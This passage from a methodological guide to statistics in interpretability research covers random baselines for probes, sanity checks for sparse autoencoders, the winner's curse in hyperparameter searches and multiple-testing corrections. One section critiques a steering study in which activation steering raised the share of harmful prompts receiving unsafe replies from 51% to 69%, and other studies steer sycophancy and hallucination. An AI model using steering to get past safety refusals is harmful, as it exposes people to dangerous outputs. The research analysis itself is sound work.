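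Success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text. Raj had the four models write replies to 24 prompts per behaviour, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the vectors worked in both directions. For hallucination (making up facts), the average score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with it, whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it. Disruption could explain both increases, but Raj did not test this here by steering with random directions.

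## Measuring probe accuracy against random labels and random networks

A probe that is right 51% of the time on 10,000 balanced, independent examples is two standard errors above chance, so with enough data even a trivial link between activations and labels becomes significant. A much higher accuracy can mislead too. To tell nouns from verbs, a probe often needs only to identify the word and give it its usual label, and the activations at a word usually make the word easy to identify, even in an untrained network. Probes therefore need random baselines as much as steering vectors do. Researchers mainly use three:

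| Baseline | What the researcher randomises | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | Which label goes with which example | Whether the activations predict the labels at all |
| Control task | One arbitrary label per word, used wherever the word appears | How well the probe could do by memorising words |
| Random network | The model's weights | Whether training the model made the property easier to read |

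### Permuted labels

The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, refits the probe, scores it, and repeats this many times. Ranking the real probe's score among the scores from shuffled labels gives a Monte Carlo p-value, using the same formula as for random directions. Some papers include only one shuffled run, which is far too few. Refitting a linear probe takes seconds, so there is little reason not to run 999 shuffles.

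The researcher has to shuffle labels by whole independent unit. In the earlier example of tokens from 50 responses, the unit is the response, and a probe could score well by memorising each response's label. Probes trained on labels shuffled response by response can memorise them just as well, so their high scores reveal the faulty data split. Shuffling token by token hides the fault, because the tokens in a response no longer share a label that a probe could memorise. The shuffled probes then score about 50%, and the real probe looks impressive by comparison.

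Shuffling labels only within groups tests whether a probe detects more than group membership. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes. The shuffled probes used the regularisation strength chosen for the real ones, which may have put them at a slight disadvantage, but probably one far too small to explain these gaps.

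Beating permuted labels shows only that the activations contain some information about the label, and the input text contains such information too.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag from the 45 in use, drawn according to how common each tag is, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word and can only guess for words that were not in its training data. Their second task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. For the control version, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules to follow in every sentence: point to itself, to the first word or to the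 last word.

A probe's **selectivity** is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are some of the results for part-of-speech probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
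| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the two large networks can learn arbitrary tags almost as well. On the dependency task, the large network with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%), so its accuracy can't rule out that it solved the real task by memorising. Cutting the number of hidden units reliably helped to restrain probes. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't reliably help, although it was then the most popular method.

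Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes are slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to extract from it.

Their tables give no spread over training runs or over draws of the random tags. With thousands of distinct words, differences between draws mostly average out, and a gap like 26.0 to 4.5 is large enough to trust anyway, but the drop from 4.5 to 4.1 with dropout may be noise. Results can vary much more when a control task assigns one label to each of a few dozen positions or prompt templates, so the researcher should average over several draws.

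Some later papers question whether memorising words is the right standard. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word only one tag, while in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words, which is not true of any real language task.

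*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity ranked methods incorrectly. Its method reads out properties with a trained prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method's accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. This small gap made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The proposed explanation is that the model's own representations identify each word, so high accuracy on random tags doesn't necessarily come from the probe.

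*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Arbitrary labels take many bits even if a probe eventually learns them all, so this measure penalises memorising without tuning the probe's size. Selectivity is easier to calculate and works well for choosing between probes on the same activations. It is less reliable for comparing models or layers, because they also differ in how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations.

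### The dead salmon

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the task. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes of the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests at a threshold of p < 0.001, chance alone produces about ten positive results. The study helped persuade neuroscientists to examine their statistics more carefully.

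Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. They cite earlier work that found this for saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction), probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. In their own smallest example, they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

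They don't think correcting for multiple tests would be enough. They think the deeper problem is that many incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well. If a network has two redundant pathways that can each produce a behaviour, a search for the responsible circuit may return either one. They propose that researchers specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, and then report its uncertainty as they would for any other estimate. They regard comparing with random networks as only a minimum requirement.

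Their version of that comparison applies the same method to the trained network and to networks of the same architecture with random weights, then ranks the trained network's score among the others. They tried it on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation each time:

| Property | Model | Weights randomised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | Every layer beat guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks |
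| Parts of speech | BERT | All | Only the middle layers differed significantly |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | All except the word embeddings | The final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random networks |

For sentiment, they averaged the activations within each of 1,000 sentences and fitted a linear probe at every layer. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers but did not reach significance. For parts of speech, they used 500 sentences and fitted one logistic regression per layer. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier studies, but the effect sizes were much smaller when measured against random networks than against a baseline that always chose the most common tag.

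The third task repeats an experiment from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which fitted linear probes to a model's activations for place names to try to extract a map of the world. The score is R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe explains. According to the text of the Dead Salmons paper, R² was about 0.12 for the word embeddings alone and "decreases" to about 0.38 after randomised layers. That would be an increase, so either the word or at least one of the numbers is wrong. It is unclear which, so neither value is safe to quote. The comparison between trained and random layers doesn't depend on them.

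### What 20 random networks can show

With 20 random networks, as with 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network does as well as the trained model, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

The researchers tested all 12 layers of this version of BERT. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p ≤ 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. The Holm correction has the same requirement for the smallest p-value. Under the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, p-values of 0.048 would be significant only if all 12 layers reached them. So the result for the middle layers can't be significant under any of the usual corrections, although the salmon study was an argument for making them. The result is still plausible, because the layers that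 passed are the ones where earlier studies found the most syntactic information. The fact that several layers passed is weaker evidence than it seems, since neighbouring layers have similar activations.

At every layer, at least one of the 20 random networks did as well as BERT on sentiment. Pretraining may still have helped, since BERT's growing advantage in later layers suggests a real difference that the test was too weak to detect. Random networks need no training, so running the same 1,000 sentences through 239 of them would take little compute. Up to 11 could then match BERT without the uncorrected p-value exceeding 0.05. More sentences would also help. At 75% accuracy, a score on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the part of this noise that differs between networks widens the spread of the random scores.

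More random networks can't replace further pretraining runs, which a claim about BERT's pretraining in general would need.

Probes can be equally accurate but rely on different information. Hewitt and Liang also trained linear part-of-speech probes on an untrained network that processed ELMo's word vectors. Accuracy was 96.3%, almost the same as the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was only 20.6, compared with 31.4 for the second layer. Words are harder to identify in the second layer, so the probe there probably relies more on something other than word identity. The similar accuracies therefore don't show that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang also cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones once the probes had less training data. A probe can't memorise many words from few examples,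 so the comparison is worth repeating with a small training set.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

A researcher can also randomise the interpretability tool and leave the model unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder's encoder determines which of its many components, or latents, are active for a given activation. Its decoder has a direction for each latent and adds up the directions of the active ones to reconstruct the activation. If training discovers meaningful features, an autoencoder that can't learn its directions or its activation patterns should do much worse than a fully trained one.

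They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions on four measures. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. Sparse probing predicts a concept, such as a text's topic, from the single best latent. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. In AutoInterp, one language model describes a latent in words and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it.

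This table gives the means and standard deviations over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The standard deviations of explained variance were at most 0.004.

| Version | What stays random | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
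| Frozen decoder | All directions | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder's weights | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

On AutoInterp, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Each score comes from a single run, with 200 latents per autoencoder. The comparisons across five levels of sparsity also used one seed each. Training one autoencoder takes about 12 hours on one GPU, so 20 random versions would take far more compute than they would for a probe.

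In sparse probing, an autoencoder with entirely random directions kept 87% of the fully trained one's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance.

The paper's table does not fully support its summary that the baselines match trained autoencoders. The summary uses the best baseline for each measure, which is the frozen decoder for sparse probing and the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing. No single baseline comes close on every measure, and the causal editing score falls from 0.72 to about 0.55 with fully frozen directions.

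Three seeds are also too few to show that two versions perform equally well. The soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008 in causal editing has a 95% interval of about ±0.10, so the true difference could be considerable in either direction. Across two models and three layers, one-sided Welch tests found the fully trained version significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Of the 60 sparse probing and causal editing comparisons, 19 were not significant, which is nearly a third, although the paper puts the share at roughly a quarter.

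Some of the causal editing comparisons could hardly have shown a difference. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained ones. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder had an explained variance of zero, yet its causal editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. These results support the paper's main point, that the usual measures are poor evidence of meaningful features, more than its claim that the baselines do as well as fully trained autoencoders.

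The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction that training favours. Luo and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that even a partly aligned direction can produce most of the full effect. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a new direction, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681 and the sparse probing score to 0.637.

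Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data does not require choosing a baseline, because the true features are known. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions active much more often than others. All four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

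### What was present and what was learned

A BERT with random weights still receives the text, whereas the salmon had no information about the photographs. Each word has its own vector, and the average of these vectors over a sentence partly preserves which words the sentence contained. A probe can therefore learn that "dreadful" usually occurs in negative reviews. Unlike the salmon's brain activity, the probe's success is a false positive only if the researcher concludes from it that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

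The same objection applies to sparse autoencoders trained on random models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that, in many settings, their reconstruction and AutoInterp scores were similar to those of autoencoders trained on real Pythia models. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* replied that a random model still preserves the identity of its input token, so the autoencoder finds features that respond to a single token. Such features are the easiest to describe, which would explain the high scores. The commenter noted that all three of the random model's features shown in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Three examples are weak evidence, but the paper also recommends measuring how abstract the features are, in addition to using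 random baselines.

The right baseline therefore depends on the claim. If a researcher only wants to know whether a property can be read from a layer, for example to build a monitor, permuted labels and a fair test set are enough. Showing that training made the property readable requires a comparison with random networks. For a claim that the layers compute something beyond the meanings of individual words, the baseline should keep the trained word embeddings, as in the geography experiment, or use word vectors from elsewhere.

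Barenholtz (2026) took the second approach in *World Properties without World Models*, using the place names from *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' static embeddings, which are fixed vectors based on which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Linear probes on these averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2 in the original study. In the cases Barenholtz could examine, the language models' advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country, not from locating them within it. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, did as well as Pythia-2.8B.

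Static embeddings are learned from text, so this baseline tests something different from a random network. Pythia-160M's final layers clearly beat random layers at predicting coordinates, which shows that training made location easier to read. But since static vectors can match a much larger Pythia model, the probe's success doesn't show that the model has anything like a map.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper limit to the comparison. The floor is the best R² that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best that the full input allows. The normalised score is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers:

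$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, then tested them on noisier data. The R² of a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a result, $U$ went from 0.78 to 0.82. The model was still extracting about the same share of the information left in the data, so the drop in R² didn't show that its representation had deteriorated. Garg could calculate both limits exactly in this experiment, but researchers have to estimate them for real language models, and a ceiling estimated too low makes $U$ too high.

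## Choosing the best layer, strength or seed

Comparisons with random baselines are fair only if the researcher fixed the layer, strength and seed beforehand. Most researchers search for them instead. *Sweep Less, Steer More* describes a full search over 22 layers and 5 strengths, or 110 steered runs per behaviour. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model between calm and stormy prose, tested 224 configurations. Searching is sensible because the best layer differs between models and behaviours, but the highest score in a large search is usually partly due to luck.

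### How big a lead chance produces

Suppose a researcher tries a steering vector at 32 layers and 5 strengths, and none of the 160 configurations has any effect. Each score is the same true value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 5.3 points above the average. There is a 98% chance that at least one score exceeds the true value by more than 1.96 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a single comparison.

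A standard error of two points is optimistic for many steering experiments. With 100 prompts and one of 4.9 points, as in an earlier example, the best of 160 configurations would look 13 points better than average.

| Independent configurations | Expected lead of the best (standard deviations) | Lead with noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 160 | 2.67 | 5.3 |

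In real searches the noise isn't independent. Steering at layer 15 does much the same as steering at layer 16, and all configurations face the same prompts. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score best. Their formula separates the noise that all candidates share from the noise specific to each one. Shared noise moves every score equally, so it can't affect the winner's lead over the average. If the noise in any two configurations has correlation $\rho$, the expected lead is

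$$\kappa_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\kappa_K$ is the value in the table's middle column for $K$ configurations. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the lead to 2.7 points.

Correlation between neighbouring layers alone reduces the lead less. If the 32 layers formed eight blocks of four interchangeable layers, and only two of the five strengths were effectively different, there would be 16 independent configurations and the lead would still be 3.5 points.

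If the configurations really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When the true differences and the independent noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of 160 configurations scores 7.6 points above average but is actually 3.8 points better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, found that this upward bias in the winning score is largest with small samples, noisy data and near-ties, and small when one option is clearly best.

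Hu and Tang measured the bias in practice. Their models chose among four rewrites in each round and reused the same items over many rounds. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 1 to 5 points with 256 selection items and by 13 to 20 points with only 16. Some steering searches use even fewer items. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tried each combination of layer and strength on five questions. With so few questions, the search is also more likely to pick a poor setting. For this reason, Cawley and Talbot (2010) argue in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that a selection criterion needs low variance as much as it needs to be unbiased.

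### New seeds with the old items

Rerunning a possibly lucky winner with new seeds removes only part of the bias if the items stay the same.

Suppose again that no configuration has any effect. Suppose also that each score has a variance of 4 squared points, with 3 coming from how well the prompts happen to suit that configuration and 1 from the seed. On average, the winner's lead of 5.3 points then consists of 4.0 points of luck with the prompts and 1.3 points of luck with the seed. New seeds remove only the 1.3 points. The configuration won partly because it happened to suit these prompts, and it will suit them again in every rerun. With five new seeds, the researcher can expect an average lead of 4.0 points and a 95% t interval of roughly 2.8 to 5.2. More seeds would narrow the interval around 4.0, even though the true effect is zero.

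### What the topological steering study held out

Guérand and Nguyen reran their selected configuration on five seeds. Their method builds a steering vector from clusters of activations instead of from the average of all harmful prompts. They measure the gain as the number of standard deviations separating harmful from harmless prompts along this vector, minus the same number for the plain difference of means. The average gain of 0.0092 and its t interval, quoted earlier, come from these five reruns.

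| Step | What it used |
|---|---|
| Building the vectors | Training prompts only |
| Searching layers 8 to 20 and other settings | The gain on held-out prompts |
| Rerunning the leading candidates on five new seeds and dropping weak ones | The gain on the same held-out prompts |
| Picking the final configuration | Judge models' verdicts on a fixed set of harmful prompts |
| Reporting | The same gain and the same kind of verdicts, with no further set of prompts described |

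The search therefore used the held-out prompts, although the vectors were computed without them. The interval describes variation between seeds on one data split, and results from the same five seeds helped determine which candidates survived. Guérand and Nguyen did guard against seed noise by running a baseline with 20 seeds and requiring later gains to exceed a threshold based on its spread, but they had no similar safeguard against chance gains on these particular prompts. The gain of 0.0092 is also tiny, about half a percent of the 1.97 standard deviations by which the plain difference of means separated the prompts in a separate run on the same model.

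They also compared six models, choosing for each the layer with the largest held-out gain. All six gains were positive, but this is weak evidence. If each of the 13 layers were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, independently of the others, the largest of the 13 would be negative only once in 8,192 tries. Correlation between layers makes a negative result more likely, but the largest gain would still usually be positive. They also scored the difference of means at the layer with the largest gain, not at its own best layer. In Gemma-2-9B it scored only 0.499 at that layer, compared with 1.95 to 1.98 in the other models, and it might have scored much higher at another layer.

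The effect on behaviour is more convincing. With steering, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe reply rose from 51% to 69%, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3. Selection alone probably can't explain such a large change. But the comparison is with no steering, so it doesn't show that the topological vector works better than the plain difference of means. Testing that would require scoring both vectors on new prompts, each at its own best layer.

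### Choosing and testing on different data

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* uses the term circular analysis, or double dipping, for making a choice and testing it on the same data. The simplest remedy is to choose on one set of items and test on another. Luck with the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the bias disappears on average. *Sweep Less, Steer More* picks its settings on 50 validation questions and reports accuracy on 50 others.

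Using separate prompts for choosing and testing makes both less precise. Testing on 50 prompts instead of 100 raises the standard error of a 60% success rate from 4.9 to 6.9 percentage points. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

The tuning and test sets must also stay separate across seeds. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered models to be less sycophantic. For each seed, they split their questions into a tuning half and a test half. They then fixed each vector's strength at the value selected most often across five tuning seeds. They disclose that 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each test seed had also appeared in another seed's tuning half.

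If there are too few examples to set any aside, a researcher can use **nested cross-validation**. For each part of the data, the researcher chooses the layer using only the other parts, then tests that choice on the part left out. This is practical for probes. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated datasets of 40 samples with no difference between the two classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. After they tuned one kind of classifier by ordinary cross-validation, its estimated error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For another kind, this happened in 38% of the datasets. Nested cross-validation removed almost all of the bias.

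A bootstrap can also repeat the choice. For each resample of the items, the researcher picks the configuration that scores best on it, then scores that configuration on the items the resample left out, about 37% of them. This takes no new model runs if all the scores are saved. Scoring each winner on the resampled items instead would keep the bias.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly splits the items in half when comparing tuned prompts. Scoring the winner on the items used to choose it gave results 1 to 3 points above the paper's reference value on average. But the reference value weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so part of the gap arises because the winner really is better than the others. A winner chosen on one half of the items and scored on the other half is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.2 to 1.8 points lower than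 the winner scored on all the items.

When a claim is about a method, the search is part of that method, so the researcher should repeat it with every seed. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) also recommends keeping tuning seeds separate from test seeds. Repeating a 110-run search five times takes 550 runs. In the topological steering study, the two search stages took about 2.2 hours on one GPU, so five repetitions would take about 11 hours, which seems feasible.

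A smaller search also helps. *Sweep Less, Steer More* ranks layers by how well the training activations separate along the steering vector, which requires no steered runs. Trying five strengths at only the top three layers took 15 runs instead of 110 and recovered a median of 97% of the full search's improvement. The percentage is rough because one test question is worth 2 points. Another option is to choose one setting for all behaviours. In a similar comparison, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that with ten or fewer seeds, tuning separately for each environment was several times as biased as choosing one setting for all of them.

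When new data can't be collected, the correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a valid confidence interval for the winner, regardless of how the candidates depend on one another.

### Giving every method the same search

A researcher might try method A in 160 configurations and method B in five, then score both on the same items used to choose the settings. In the earlier example, this would give A about 3 points from noise alone. Scoring on fresh items removes this advantage, but A still benefits from better tuning. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that running a baseline at its default settings isn't always fair either.

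*LocUS* (2026) handles this well by choosing the strength separately for each steering method, model and task on validation data and reporting the result on test data. *Selective Steering* (2026) compares several methods of choosing layers, but tests them all at the steering angle that works best for its own method. The paper describes this as a fair comparison because the angle is fixed. This does isolate the choice of layers at that angle, but the other methods might have done better at different angles.

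Random vectors need the same search over settings as steering vectors, even when the test items are new. Kelkar and colleagues chose each steering vector's setting from four strengths in either direction, but ran the ten random vectors only at the setting chosen for the steering vector. If reversing a vector reverses its effect, picking the better sign for each random vector would put it 0.8 standard deviations beyond the random mean on average. That gain reflects a real property of the vector, so holding out questions doesn't remove it. It matters more for Qwen 3 32B, where the three most successful vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random mean, than for Gemma 2 27B, where the vectors were 2.5 to 3.8 beyond it. Kelkar and colleagues also caution that part of the effect in Qwen may come from disruption.

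An equal search for 19 random directions over 160 configurations takes 3,040 runs, another good reason to narrow the search first.

### Correcting for several tests

Testing all 160 configurations separately at the 5% level would produce about eight false positives if none had a real effect, a problem the dead salmon study illustrated. A researcher who uses separate items to choose one configuration then needs to run only one test. But a researcher who tests a vector for each of several behaviours still runs several tests.

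**Holm's method** limits the probability of even one false positive to 5%. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The **Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The researcher compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05k/m$, finds the largest p-value that passes, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant.

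Here are both methods for five invented p-values:

| p-value | Holm threshold | Holm result | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Significant | 0.010 | Significant |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Significant | 0.020 | Significant |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | Not significant | 0.030 | Significant |
| 0.042 | 0.025 | Not significant | 0.040 | Not significant |
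| 0.300 | 0.050 | Not significant | 0.050 | Not significant |

Without correction, four results would be significant. A plain Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.010, would leave one.

Holm's method limits the probability of accepting any absent effect to 5%. Suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ effects are absent. Before the method first accepts one of these, it can have accepted at most the $m - m_0$ real effects, so its threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. The probability that any of the $m_0$ p-values falls below this threshold is at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or a certain kind of positive dependence.

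Holm's method suits a paper that makes a few separate claims, and controlling the false discovery rate suits a scan of many layers or features that the researcher will follow up. Both corrections are hard to pass with few seeds. A two-sided exact test on five paired seeds can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so no result could pass at the 0.05 level. Neither method shrinks the estimated effects, so the best result from a search still looks stronger than it should.

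### Reporting the best seed

The best of three seeds lies 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and the best of five lies 1.16 above. For method A, with a standard deviation of 4 points, these gaps are 3.4 and 4.7 points. Comparing best seeds also favours methods whose results vary more between seeds. If A and B had the same average but standard deviations of 4 and 1.7 points, the best of five seeds for A would beat the best of five for B by 2.7 points on average.

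Guérand and Nguyen report both their best gain, 0.0127, and the mean, 0.0092, so readers can use the mean. Reporting only the best seed makes sense for someone who will release that one vector, since some vectors really are better than others, but the score should come from items that were not used to choose it.

### Adding seeds until the result is significant

Running more seeds only if the results so far aren't significant is also a form of selection. One extra look raises the false-positive rate only to about 8%, as in the earlier example, but more looks raise it further. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect, starting with 10 observations per group and testing after every new one, up to 50. They got false positives 22% of the time. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated 200 looks at the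 ranking of six equally accurate models, and ordinary 95% methods produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

In *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, Reinagel (2023) argues that scenarios in which researchers keep adding samples indefinitely tend to be unrealistic, because few who work with patients or live animals can do this. Interpretability researchers often can keep adding seeds, for example when a steering vector takes only minutes to build.

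Researchers can add seeds without raising the error rate if they plan for it. If they test once, then again after doubling the number of seeds, a significance threshold of about 0.029 for each test keeps the overall error rate near 5% in large samples. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents a permutation test for reinforcement learning that lets researchers add seeds in batches up to a fixed maximum. In one example with batches of five and a maximum of 30, five seeds per algorithm were enough to find a significant difference between two algorithms on one task, but 30 were not enough on another. With so few seeds, the test's exact guarantee applies to the claim that the two score distributions differ, and the guarantee for a difference in means holds only in large samples.

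## Whether repeated runs find the same directions, features and circuits

With enough seeds, a researcher can estimate a method's average score precisely and still not know whether the runs found the same direction, feature or circuit. Suppose two of method A's steering vectors each make the model answer 66% of prompts in the target style. The vectors could be nearly identical or, as Luo and colleagues' results suggest, point in quite different directions. Someone who only wants cheerful replies can ignore the difference, but a researcher who claims to have found the model's direction for cheerfulness, or the connections that carry out a task, needs to know whether another run would find them again.

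### Measures of agreement and their chance values

For two directions $u$ and $v$, the usual measure is the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Random directions in thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero.

The features of a sparse autoencoder have no fixed order, so a researcher has to pair up the features of two runs before comparing them. Here are invented cosines between three features from one run and three from another:

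| | Feature X | Feature Y | Feature Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Feature Q | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Feature R | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If we match each feature in the first run to its nearest neighbour, all three have a match above 0.7, but P and Q both match X. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which is P–X, Q–Y and R–Z, and only two of these pairs exceed 0.7. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They match encoder and decoder vectors separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They found little difference in practice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching.

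Random features would almost never count as shared under this rule, but their average best cosine would still be above zero because each feature has thousands of candidates. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.15. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of features above 0.7 and the share that pass the strict rule. Together, these three measures are more informative than any one of them.

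A circuit is a set of connections, or edges, between a model's components that together account for a behaviour. The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. If two runs each select ten edges and have seven in common, the index is 7/13, or 0.54. This is lower than the percentage of edges they share, which is 70%. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means that they share 89% of their edges.

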